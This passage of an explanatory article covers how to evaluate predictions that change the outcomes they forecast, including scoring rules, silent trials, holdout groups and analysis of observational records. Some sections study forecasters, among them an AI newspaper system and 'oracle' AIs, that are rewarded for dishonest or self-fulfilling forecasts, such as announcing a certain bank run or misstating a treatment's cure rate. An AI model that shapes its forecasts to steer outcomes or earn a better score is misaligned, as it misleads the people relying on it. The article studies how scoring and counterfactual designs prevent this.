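| B | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 10 |

From highest to lowest, the groups rank A, B, C by risk of dropping out and B, C, A by benefit from advising. If the school flags and advises group A, it prevents 6 dropouts, and its flags match what happens to 194 of the 300 students (65%). If it flags and advises group B instead, it prevents 25 dropouts, but its flags match what happens to only 115 students (38%). Flagging A also scores better against Y(0), the outcome each student would have without advising, with 67% of students flagged correctly compared with 47% for flagging B. A school that chose between these policies by predictive validity, even measured perfectly, would therefore keep 19 fewer students.

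This doesn't settle which ranking to use. Raji and colleagues note that ranking by risk reflects a commitment to protect the worst-off, and that risk is easier to estimate than benefit. Child welfare agencies have a duty to respond whenever a child seems to be in danger, regardless of how much an investigation would help. When places are limited, though, ranking by benefit achieves the most improvement on average. Raji and colleagues want institutions to debate the choice openly, because many have made it just by adopting an existing tool. For example, US homelessness services widely adopted a vulnerability questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT after the federal government required them to have a formal way to set priorities. The questionnaire ranks people by their risk of returning to homelessness without extra housing support.

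In the example, a large gap between the two rankings also shows that advising does very little for the students most likely to drop out, so the school may need to offer them something else.

Ranking patients by risk and ranking them by benefit sometimes give the same order. The liver patients' predicted risks with a transplant fell in a narrow range, so those at highest risk without one generally stood to gain the most from it. Some decisions need only a prediction of the outcome. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has to predict whether it will rain, but already knows that an umbrella would keep them dry.

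### Why accuracy doesn't measure usefulness

Hospitals often choose an alert system by testing it on records from before anyone responded to its alerts. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) shows that the number of true positives in such a test is the most cases the system could prevent. In its example, a model triggers an alert when a newborn's predicted risk of sepsis in the next week is above 5%. The true positives are the babies who would have triggered an alert and did develop sepsis. Alerts couldn't have helped the other babies who developed sepsis, because the model would have missed them.

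If the treatment works equally well for everyone, this number also ranks models correctly. A treatment that prevents half of the cases it is given to would prevent 50 with a model that has 100 true positives and 40 with a model that has 80. But suppose 100 babies would respond to treatment and 100 others are too ill for it to help. A model that finds only the first group has the same number of true positives and misses as a model that finds only the second, but the second model is useless because treatment can't help any of the babies it finds.

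Timing can also break the link. Schuler and colleagues simulated patients as points drifting along a line. A patient had the outcome if its point went too far to the right. The intervention pushed the point to the left, but it might come too late if the point was already moving fast. They tested four alert thresholds on old data and then in a simulated trial with 1,000 patients in each arm.

| Alert when risk exceeds | True positives in old data | Share of alerts that were true positives | Outcomes prevented in the trial |
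|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 702 | 77% | 606 |
| 40% | 348 | 80% | 74 |
| 60% | 98 | 72% | 0 |
| 80% | 13 | 62% | 27 |

The 40% threshold had the most precise alerts, but it prevented far fewer outcomes per alert than the 20% threshold, probably because many of its alerts came too late. (At 80%, the trial beat the supposed maximum of 13 because both figures are estimates and subject to chance.)

Even a perfect forecast of the outcome may not help much with choosing an action. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) considers a college where students may leave after the first year for one of two reasons. Some are overworked at a job, which financial aid would fix, and others lack the maths, which tutoring would fix. Midterm grades predict well who will leave, but they don't show which kind of help a student needs.

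We can illustrate their model with 1,600 students who each have a 25% chance of being overworked and, independently, a 25% chance of lacking the maths. Of these, 900 have neither problem and will return, 300 are only overworked, 300 only lack the maths, and 100 have both problems. The college can fix one problem per student, at a cost of 0.3 times the value of keeping a student.

| What the college knows about each student | Wrong predictions of who leaves | Best policy | Students kept | Value after costs |
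|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they will leave | 0 | Tutor all 700 who will leave | 300 | 90 |
| Whether they are overworked | 300 | Give aid to the 400 who are | 300 | 180 |
| Whether maths is their only problem | 400 | Tutor those 300 | 300 | 210 |

The perfect forecast is the least useful information here, because the college has to tutor 700 students to keep 300, while the most useful information is the kind that predicts worst. Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove that, in models of this kind, knowing the outcome is the best single basis for action only when one action works for everybody who needs help. In the proof, the measurement that beats the forecast picks out exactly the people whom the action would save, so the theorem shows little more than that it is better to know who will benefit than who is at risk. The college would still have to find a test that identifies those who will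 benefit, and the model assumes that the college already knows how each problem leads to students leaving.

### Scoring a forecast of what will happen in use

If an institution wants to predict what will happen while people are acting on the prediction, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a simplified Covid-19 example in which policy makers order social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. Any forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak and should have been 0%, while any other forecast is followed by an outbreak and should have been 100%. The 1954 theorem doesn't help here because the policy makers' reaction changes abruptly at the threshold.

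When a correct forecast exists, the usual scoring rules may not give it the best score. The last section showed this for one bank and squared error. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that the problem is general. They call a forecast honest if it equals the probability that the forecaster expects after announcing it. For every strictly proper scoring rule, including squared error, there are reactions for which the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score. If the reaction is a randomly drawn smooth curve, under mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is 0% or 100%.

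Their example updates Merton's bank. A newspaper's AI system predicts whether there will be a run on a bank, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If it announces a probability *p*, the actual probability becomes

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The added term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three forecasts are correct. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, although the bank will probably survive after a 10% forecast and probably fail after a 90% forecast. Announcing that a run is certain scores better than either, at 0.054, and a run then follows 94.6% of the time.

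With only two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as desired, provided there is a limit to how strongly events react to the forecast. But the rewards for accuracy have to vary enormously. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. When several forecasts would be honest, the rule would also still favour either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, and the remaining error grows with the forecaster's influence.

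Forecasts become honest if the forecaster treats past outcomes as fixed and fits them, as the retrained bank model did. But someone still has to choose the first forecast. If the newspaper starts at 55% and repeatedly updates to the actual probability, its forecast falls to 10%, but if it starts at 65%, its forecast rises to 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, and what happens to the bank depends on where the newspaper started.

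### Scoring only the answers nobody saw

An older proposal avoids this by changing what the forecaster has to predict. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers how to stop "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, from choosing answers for their effects on people. In its "counterfactual oracle", a random event with a small probability hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores it against the outcome. Otherwise, people read the answer and the system gets a score of zero whatever happens.

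The system can therefore gain only when its answer influenced nobody. With a proper scoring rule, its best answer is what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer and usual practice continues. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a causal diagram. In the diagram, the real world no longer affects the system's reward, so the system has no reason to make its own predictions come true.

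Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When the prediction was hidden, a company made its ordinary profit. When investors and customers saw it, the profit was 70% of the ordinary figure plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would ordinarily have made 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6, and the network would have had to publish a prediction of 10.5 to be correct. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but stayed well above zero on published ones. An evaluator who checked only the published predictions would conclude that the network had not learned its task, even though it had learned exactly what its designers wanted.

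That gap is welcome for some purposes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to be self-defeating. Suppose policy makers in the Covid-19 example would act only if they saw the forecast. A system scored only on hidden answers would then predict an outbreak, and publishing that prediction would prevent the outbreak without counting against the system.

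The method works only for questions that someone can settle while the system's answer is hidden. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone still gives the treatment and records the result when the answer is hidden. The method also fails if the institution responds to a hidden answer by asking a second system the same question, because the first system is then predicting an outcome shaped by the second's answer. Even when the method works, a single forecast of what happens under usual practice isn't enough to decide which action to take.

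### Forecasts that depend on the action

The Covid-19 forecaster can escape the dilemma by making two forecasts, a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Both are correct whatever the policy makers then do. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* calls the outcome forecast-invariant in such cases, meaning that once the action is known, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome's probability:

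P(outcome | action, forecast) = P(outcome | action).

The paper proves that if we know only which variables can affect which, a correct set of conditional forecasts is guaranteed to exist only when the action separates the forecast from the outcome. One of the two main ways this separation can fail is that the forecast might affect the outcome by a route other than the action. If the public reads "an outbreak is certain without distancing" and stays at home without an order, there may be no outbreak. The forecaster can deal with this by conditioning the forecasts on the public's behaviour as well as on the order.

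The other difficulty is that an unrecorded factor might influence both the action and the outcome. Suppose nurses visit every patient whose forecast risk is high, but only those who look ill when it is low. The patients they visit after a low forecast will be sicker on average, so the outcome rate among visited patients depends on the forecast even though a visit helps equally in both cases.

### Actions that nobody takes

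Nobody can check a conditional forecast for an action that the institution didn't take, and this is a serious weakness. The same paper adapts an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), restated here for a hospital. In this version, treatment A cures 50% of patients, treatment B cures 25%, and doctors always choose the treatment with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both rates honestly, the doctors choose A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that A cures only 20%, the doctors choose B. The forecast for B is correct, and the forecaster gets a better score, with an expected error of only 0.19, because an outcome with a 25% chance is less uncertain than one with a 50% chance. Half as many patients recover, and the false claim about A is never tested because nobody receives A.

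Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem extends beyond squared error. If the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no rule for scoring a single forecaster can guarantee the right choice unless it accounts for which outcomes the decision-maker prefers. The hospital could include its preferences by paying the forecaster according to how well patients do. But it would then have to put a value on every possible outcome, and the forecaster would have no particular reason to get the probabilities exactly right.

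Chen and colleagues (2011) proposed choosing actions partly at random. The hospital example shows that randomness alone isn't enough. Suppose doctors give the better-looking treatment to 90% of patients and the other treatment to the remaining 10%, chosen at random.

| How the hospital chooses and scores | Error if honest | Error if the forecaster claims that A cures 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better-looking treatment | 0.25 | 0.19 |
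| 90% / 10%, ordinary score | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 90% / 10%, each error divided by the probability of the treatment given | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Under the ordinary score, the forecaster can still do better by lying, because only 10% of patients get A and errors about A therefore count for too little. Dividing each error by the probability of the treatment the patient received makes both forecasts count equally, however often doctors use each treatment. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering doctors towards B, and the false claim about A worsens its score by 0.09.

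*Joint Scoring Rules* objects that people often can't commit themselves to taking a bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. It proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each on how much more accurate it is than the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering doctors towards an easily predicted treatment, because that improves every forecaster's accuracy equally. If one forecaster claims that A cures 20%, a rival can give the correct figure of 50%. A hospital that goes by the most favourable forecast for each treatment will then choose A, and the rival will win by 0.09. The idea is promising but has little evidence behind it yet, because the main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and the experiments used only a toy environment.

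Another option, from the conditional forecasts paper, is to estimate how unpredictable the outcomes were and subtract that from the error. The forecaster would then get no credit for steering doctors towards B. But if doctors never use A, the forecaster is still not penalized for the false claim about A.

A court that detains everyone above a set score has the same problem with its vendor's forecasts of what these defendants would do if released. In principle, the court could test the forecasts by releasing each defendant with a small known probability. But if it released one in 1,000, each released defendant would have to represent 1,000, and a single missed court date could change the assessment of the vendor.

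## How can an experiment separate foresight from influence?

A court that releases a few randomly chosen defendants whom it would otherwise detain is running an experiment. Because they are chosen at random, the released and detained groups differ only by chance, even in unrecorded ways. Ordinary records can't offer this comparison because, as Raji and colleagues point out, a person's recorded features usually determine the risk score completely, so people with the same features get the same score. The institution has to create the variation itself, and its choice of what to vary determines what it can learn.

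| Design | What the institution does | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Computes every prediction and shows none | The outcome under usual practice, and so predictive validity |
| Holdout group | Withholds the prediction in randomly chosen cases | Also the effect of using the prediction in a single case |
| Cluster or stepped-wedge trial | Gives the system to randomly chosen staff or sites, or on random dates | The effect of having the system at all |
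| Separate arms | Hides some predictions, shows others and acts on the rest | The effects of disclosure and of action, one by one |

### Silent running

In silent running, a system makes predictions about live cases while nobody sees or acts on its output. Hospitals also call this a silent trial or, according to *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), a shadow evaluation. Since the predictions can't affect care, comparing them with patients' outcomes measures predictive validity directly.

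*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than guessing, when it ran silently, with doctors not acting on its predictions. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all changed. After they dealt with these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data. If doctors had been acting on the predictions, the developers would also have had to consider whether successful treatment explained the drop.

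Running a model silently can take little extra work where the data it needs are already available. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a test at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. For six months in 2024, the system made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions and stored it where clinicians couldn't see it. Such a test can also expose a flaw in the original data. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside medical record systems, gives the example of developers who excluded patients based on facts that a live system can't use because they emerge only after the prediction is made.

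Standards for silent trials are still loose. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found huge variation in how hospitals run these trials and which measures they use.

Silent running would distinguish the three worlds in the 100-flag example, because 45%, 20% or 70% of the people with hidden flags would have the outcome, depending on the world. But it can't show what will happen once staff start acting on the flags. The institution could switch the system on and compare the two periods, but anything else that changed between them would also affect the comparison.

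### Withholding flags at random

A holdout group avoids this by running both conditions at once. Suppose a system would flag 200 people, and a computer withholds half of the flags at random. The outcome occurs in 45 of the 100 people whose flags staff see and in 20 of the 100 whose flags stay hidden.

The difference is 25 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the institution repeated the experiment, is

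√(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) = 0.064,

or 6.4 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 38 points, so chance is a poor explanation. The flags are causing outcomes, and the institution is in the self-fulfilling world.

The 25 points measure influence. To judge foresight, the institution has to compare its predictions with the 20% in the withheld group.

That 20% is the rate under usual practice, which may include some intervention. Suppose staff act on all 100 visible flags, and also on 25 of the withheld cases because they were already worried about those people. Showing the flags then led to 75 extra actions and 25 extra outcomes, or one extra outcome for every three extra actions. If acting had the same effect on the 25 people staff picked out themselves, it caused about 8 of the 20 outcomes in the withheld group, and the rate without any intervention would be about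 12%.

This calculation assumes that flags affect people only by prompting action. It also assumes that the 25 people respond like everyone else, which is doubtful because staff chose them for a reason. To observe the 12% directly, the institution would have to forbid staff from acting in randomly chosen cases, which is much harder to justify than letting staff use their own judgement.

Recording the actions is worthwhile even if nobody needs the 12%. Raji and colleagues want evaluators to separate the effect of a prediction on decisions from the effect of those decisions on outcomes. If the two groups have the same outcome rate, staff may have ignored the flags, and the institution would need to fix how it presents them. Or staff may have acted on every flag to no effect, and the institution would need to fix the intervention.

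### How many cases does it take?

A difference of 25 points is unusually large. If the rates were 45% with the flag and 40% without, an experiment with 100 people in each group could not reliably detect the difference, because its standard error would be about 7 points.

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. This requires the true difference to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to pass the test, plus 0.84 so that four experiments in five pass it. With *n* people in each group, that means

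*n* = 2.8² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530.

So the institution needs about 3,060 people whom the system would flag. If the system flags 500 a year, the experiment will take about six years. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many people.

The groups needn't be equal in size. Withholding only one flag in ten reduces the number of people who go without one from 1,530 to about 840, but the experiment then needs about 8,400 cases in total and takes nearly three times as long. Liu and colleagues expect effects in social settings to be small, so many experiments there probably have too few people to detect them. If an experiment with 100 people per group finds "no significant difference", that result is almost no evidence against a 5-point effect.

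### The best size for a holdout group

Institutions also need held-out cases for retraining, to avoid the underestimates that led the hospital to keep starting and stopping patients' heart attack drug. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose retraining only on people whose doctors did not use the score. They reject the easier option of using people who were scored but not treated, because those people differ from those doctors chose to treat.

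The right size is a compromise. People in the holdout group go without whatever benefit the score brings, but if there are too few of them, the retrained model will be poor and everyone else will suffer. If *N* people pass through the system and *n* of them are in the holdout group, the total cost is

*k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*).

Here *k*₁ is the average cost for a person treated without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a person treated using a score trained on *n* people. The cost can be the number of bad outcomes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that a best size exists if extra training data always help, but by less and less, and if using a score beats using none only when the score is good enough.

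Suppose *N* is 100,000, the outcome rate without a score is 10%, and the rate with a score is 0.08 + 20/*n*.

| Held out | Outcomes in holdout group | Rate for everyone else | Outcomes for everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 8.4% | 7,980 | 8,480 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8.2% | 7,380 | 8,380 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 8.1% | 6,480 | 8,480 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 8.04% | 4,020 | 9,020 |

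The best size for the holdout group is 10,000 people. Halving or doubling it adds only 100 outcomes, but a group of 1,000 adds 1,620, so it is generally safer to hold out too many people than too few. With a learning curve like this one, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a population four times as large would need a holdout group only twice as large.

Nobody knows *k*₂(*n*) beforehand, so the paper gives two methods for finding the best training size. The first estimates the cost at several sizes, fits a simple curve and calculates the size at which the total cost is lowest. The second makes fewer assumptions about the curve's shape. It builds a flexible statistical model of the total cost, tests the size with the largest expected improvement, and stops when that improvement becomes too small to matter.

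Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues demonstrate both methods on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin to prevent it. In a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year, updating the score every five years gives an *N* of about 400,000. The curve-fitting method gave a best holdout size of 10,271 (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), with 8,172 expected cases of pre-eclampsia over the five years. The flexible method gave a size of 13,313, with 8,164 expected cases. The second holdout set is about 30% larger, but the expected number of cases differs by only 0.1% because the total barely changes near its minimum.

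Either way, about 3% of the women would be in the holdout group. The case totals are rough because the learning curve came from synthetic data. The paper also states that aspirin reduces the risk to 63% of its untreated level, but its cost formula uses 37%.

In this proposal, nobody calculates a score for the women in the holdout group. It would be better to calculate the scores and hide them. The same women could then provide data for retraining, a test of how well the old score predicts outcomes, and a comparison group for measuring the score's effect.

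### When one case affects another

The same doctors or judges usually handle both the holdout group and everyone else, and what they learn in one case can affect how they handle the next. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) shows that this can bias the result in either direction.

Suppose that always following a risk score would raise a court's detention rate by 20 points. Judges who see the score in every case follow it in 80% of the cases where they would have decided otherwise, but those who see it in only half their cases follow it 50% of the time because they never fully get used to it. An experiment that shows the score in a random half of cases would find a 10-point effect, while full use would have a 16-point effect. Now suppose instead that judges tire of high-risk warnings, so they follow the score 70% of the time when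 they see it in half their cases and 60% when they see it in all of them. The experiment would then find a 14-point effect, while full use would have a 12-point effect.

The solution is to randomise the judges, so that some always see the score and others never do. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals use separate staff for the holdout group. Staff who treat both groups may learn from the flags which signs to look for, and then act on the same signs in patients whose flags are hidden.

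An experiment can also mislead when patients compete for resources. Suppose 40% of a hospital's high-risk patients have a bad outcome under usual practice. The hospital starts flagging a random half of them, and nurses spend more time with the flagged patients and less with the others. The rate falls to 35% among flagged patients and rises to 45% among the rest. The experiment shows a 10-point benefit, even though the hospital has as many bad outcomes as before. Randomising nurses wouldn't help if they all draw on the same beds. In such cases, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) recommends randomising whole sites, so that each works under a single policy.

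Trials that randomise groups of cases in this way are called cluster trials, and they need many more cases because patients at the same site tend to be similar. Statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per site and ρ is the correlation between cases at the same site. With 100 cases per site and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 3. Detecting the 5-point difference would then take about 4,560 cases in each arm, or 46 sites with the system and 46 without.

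In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the system, but in random order. Evaluators compare sites that have it with sites that are still waiting on the same date, so outside changes affect both groups. This design suits an institution that has already decided to adopt the system but can't install it everywhere at once. The comparison ends when the last site starts, because no sites are still waiting.

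Wang and Baiocchi propose a "double wedge" trial, in which some decision-makers always have the system, some never have it, some get it at random dates and some lose it at random dates. Suppose that six months into such a trial, the shares of correct decisions are as follows.

| Decision-makers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the system | 70% |
| Using it for the first time | 78% |
| Had it all along | 74% |
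| Had it until now, then lost it | 66% |

The system raises accuracy by 8 points at first use, but the gain falls to 4 points as people get used to it, perhaps because they start accepting its mistakes or ignoring its good advice. People who then lose the system do 4 points worse than if they had never had it, which suggests that they have lost some skill. An ordinary trial would measure only the 4-point difference between having the system and not having it.

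Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. Their design, the double wedge, needs many decision-makers, however. They tested it by simulating decision-makers who grew steadily more inclined to agree with the system. It estimated the overall effect more accurately than randomising single cases once there were about 175 decision-makers if this tendency was strong, or nearly 3,700 if it was weak. Few institutions have so many, so a simple split between staff who always have the system and staff who never do will often be the practical choice.

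Whichever design it uses, the institution should also run the system on the comparison group but keep its predictions hidden. It can then compare the people who were flagged with the people in the comparison group who would have been. Without the hidden predictions, it can compare only the two whole groups. If the system flags one person in twenty, a 5-point effect on flagged people becomes a difference of a quarter of a point between the groups.

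### Separating disclosure from action

All these designs treat "using the prediction" as one thing. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* instead suggests keeping some predictions hidden, showing others without acting on them, and letting the rest determine what the institution does.

Suppose a college's system predicts which students will drop out, and the college randomly assigns the students with high predicted risk to three groups. In the first group, nobody sees the prediction, and 20% drop out. In the second, only the student sees it, and 28% drop out. In the third, the student sees it and the college moves them to a slower course, and 45% drop out. Telling students the prediction therefore raises the dropout rate by 8 percentage points, and moving them raises it by another 17. A holdout group alone would have shown only the total increase of 25 points, and the college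 might have abolished the slower course but kept sending students letters about their predicted risk.

The 17 points are the effect of moving students who already know about the prediction. Students moved without being told might react differently, and the college would need a fourth arm to find out. It would also need about 440 students in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point effect.

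The middle arm is hard to maintain when a staff member sees the prediction. An adviser who knows that a student is likely to fail may be kinder, or give up sooner, without doing anything that appears in the files. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on algorithm-assisted college advising, suggests also assigning students to advisers at random. This would help show how much of the effect comes from the advisers' discretion and how much from the tool.

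### Who records the outcome?

Random assignment makes the groups comparable but doesn't guarantee that assessors measure them the same way. Suppose the true rate in the original example was 20% in both groups, but the assessors knew who had been flagged and recorded 25 doubtful cases among the flagged people as positive. The files would again show 45 positives in the flagged group and 20 in the other, even though the flags had no effect on the actual outcomes.

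The usual protection is blinded assessment, where the person who judges the outcome knows neither the prediction nor which group the case belongs to. A hospital can remove the score and any mention of it from the notes, then send the notes to an outside clinician. If that is too expensive for every case, the hospital can blind a random sample and compare the results with the original assessments. Only outcomes that require interpretation, such as diagnoses, need blinded assessment.

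Even with a blinded assessor, both groups need the same tests on the same schedule. If flagged patients are tested more, doctors will find more disease in them. When the outcome is a person's own account of their anxiety or motivation, blinding works only if that person hasn't seen their prediction.

### Objections to withholding

People's behaviour during an experiment may not last. Liu and colleagues note that clinicians may pay more attention to a tool in a trial than in routine work, and that a score shown in only some cases may stand out more. A short trial could therefore overstate the tool's effect, which is a reason to keep a small holdout group after the trial ends.

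But patients and treatments change, so last year's cases from a permanent holdout group may be a poor guide to this year's. An institution can deal with this by choosing new cases continually and reporting the results by period. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues collect their holdout cases just before each update for the same reason. Changes in how staff work are harder to undo. After five years with a system, doctors treating a patient without it no longer practise as they did before it arrived. In the double-wedge example, they would be right 66% of the time instead of 70%, so the system would seem twice as useful as it is. Only staff who have never used the system can show what the original practice would achieve.

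The most serious objection is that withholding a useful prediction may harm someone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that an institution without a holdout group can't update its model properly, so predictions get worse for everyone. In their pre-eclampsia example, the risk is about 2.04% with the score and either 2.2% or 2.35% without it, depending on which of the paper's two estimates one uses. Holding out 10,271 women would lead to roughly 16 to 32 extra cases over five years, in a total of more than 8,000. They accept that their argument fails where it is unacceptable for even one person to go without the prediction, and that it is easiest to make for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary practice usually works well and mistakes are seldom grave.

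Some experiments don't reduce the number of people who get help. For example, a clinic with enough nurses to visit only half of the people it flags can choose them by lottery and still visit just as many. Where there is a real risk of harm, Liu and colleagues call for clear rules on stopping early. The institution has to set these rules in advance and require stronger evidence at each early check, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely.

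The objection also assumes that the prediction is useful. In the example with 45 and 20 outcomes, the people whose flags stayed hidden fared better. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025 and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for three.

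## What can be recovered from records when nothing was randomised?

An institution that has never withheld predictions at random still has its ordinary records, which at best list each person's features, the prediction, what staff did and what happened next. People with high predictions would probably have had different outcomes from people with low ones even if no predictions had been issued, because the model computed the predictions from features that also affect the outcome. Simply comparing the two groups therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the predictions.

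*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that collecting more of the same data may not help. Suppose a bank summarises each borrower's debts in a single number, *x*. If its model always predicts a loss of 0.6*x* and the records show an average loss of 0.5*x*, at least three explanations fit.

| World | Loss due to the debts themselves | Loss due to the prediction | Total when the prediction is 0.6*x* |
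|---|---|---|---|
| No-effect | 0.5*x* | 0 | 0.5*x* |
| Self-fulfilling | 0.2*x* | +0.5 × prediction | 0.5*x* |
| Self-defeating | 0.8*x* | −0.5 × prediction | 0.5*x* |

The explanations differ only in what would happen under a different model. If the bank switched to one that predicts 0.2*x*, the average loss would stay at 0.5*x* in the no-effect world, fall to 0.3*x* in the self-fulfilling world and rise to 0.7*x* in the self-defeating one. The records can't show which explanation is right because the bank has never given different predictions to two borrowers with the same *x*. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever the prediction is a fixed function of the recorded features, unless the analyst adds an assumption about how features and predictions affect the outcome.

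Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, reach the same conclusion with a different argument. A difference in outcomes between people with high and low predictions shows at most that the forecaster can tell the two groups apart. They propose assigning predictions at random while the institution is still collecting data, before it trains a model. To detect a difference between rates of 45% and 40%, their formula gives about 750 people per group, roughly half the 1,530 calculated earlier for the same difference. At that size, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so about half of such experiments would fail to detect it.

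### Three exceptions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which ordinary records are enough. In one, the predictions already contain randomness. For instance, some systems add noise to their output to protect privacy, so similar people get different predictions. The records then show what happens to a given kind of person under any prediction they had some chance of getting.

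The second exception requires the model to be more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose the bank's model predicts 0.6*x* + 0.1*x*², and average losses turn out to be 0.5*x* + 0.05*x*². If the direct effect of debt is a straight line, the *x*² term in the losses must come from the predictions. Its coefficient is half the one in the predictions, so each unit of predicted loss adds 0.5 to the actual loss. This accounts for 0.3*x* of the losses' linear term and leaves 0.2*x* for the debts themselves. The bank is in the self-fulfilling world. But if large debts are disproportionately hard to repay, some of the curve comes from the debts, and this method will wrongly attribute it to the model.

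Finally, a model may output only a few categories. Suppose it labels borrowers "high risk" once their debt reaches a certain level. The direct effect of debt presumably changes smoothly, so a sudden jump in losses at that level is the effect of the label. This result applies to borrowers far from that level only if the label has the same effect on everyone.

To test these ideas, the researchers simulated the effects of predictions on real census data. They then trained a second model that used the first model's predictions as an input, and used it to forecast outcomes under a new model. In all three situations, it did about as well as a model trained on data collected while the new model was in use. When the original predictions were a linear function of the features, including them made the forecasts worse. The simulated outcomes satisfied the conditions by design, so the experiment can't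 show how often a bank's or hospital's records would satisfy them. The theory also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome, which rules out cases like the drivers who jammed the country road.

Staff decisions are often another source of variation. Even when the features fix the model's output, nurses and judges don't always follow it, so the records contain people with similar features whom the institution treated differently. Comparing these people can reveal the effect of the intervention. It can also reveal the outcome without the intervention, which an evaluator needs to judge the prediction.

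### Weighting cases by their chance of intervention

Suppose a hospital flags 200 patients as likely to be readmitted, and half of them are frail. Nurses visit 80 of the 100 frail patients and 20 of the 100 others. Of the 100 patients who get no visit, 28% are readmitted, including 12 of the 20 frail patients and 16 of the 80 others.

That figure is too low for the whole flagged group, because the nurses left mostly the stronger patients unvisited. A frail patient had a one-in-five chance of getting no visit, so each unvisited frail patient counts as five. Each of the other unvisited patients counts as 1.25. If no one had been visited, an estimated 12 × 5 + 16 × 1.25 = 80 of the 200 patients would have been readmitted, or 40%. A predicted risk of 40% would therefore have been correct, even though it looks too high next to the raw 28%.

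Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, show that it can also recover a model's squared error, AUC and calibration, even when the model is badly built. The method depends on three conditions.

The records must contain everything that influenced both the visit and the outcome. Suppose the nurses judged frailty by eye and nobody wrote it down. Every patient then appears to have had a 50% chance of a visit, so every unvisited patient gets a weight of 2. The estimate goes back to 28%, and nobody could detect the error from the records.

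Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of going without a visit. If nurses visited 99 of the 100 frail patients, the one unvisited patient would represent all 100, and the estimate would depend heavily on whether that person returned to hospital. If nurses visited all 100, there would be nobody to weight. Feng and colleagues warn in their 2023 comparison of monitoring procedures that this condition is more likely to fail the more accurate the model is. An accurate model that clinicians follow closely is therefore among the hardest to evaluate in this way.

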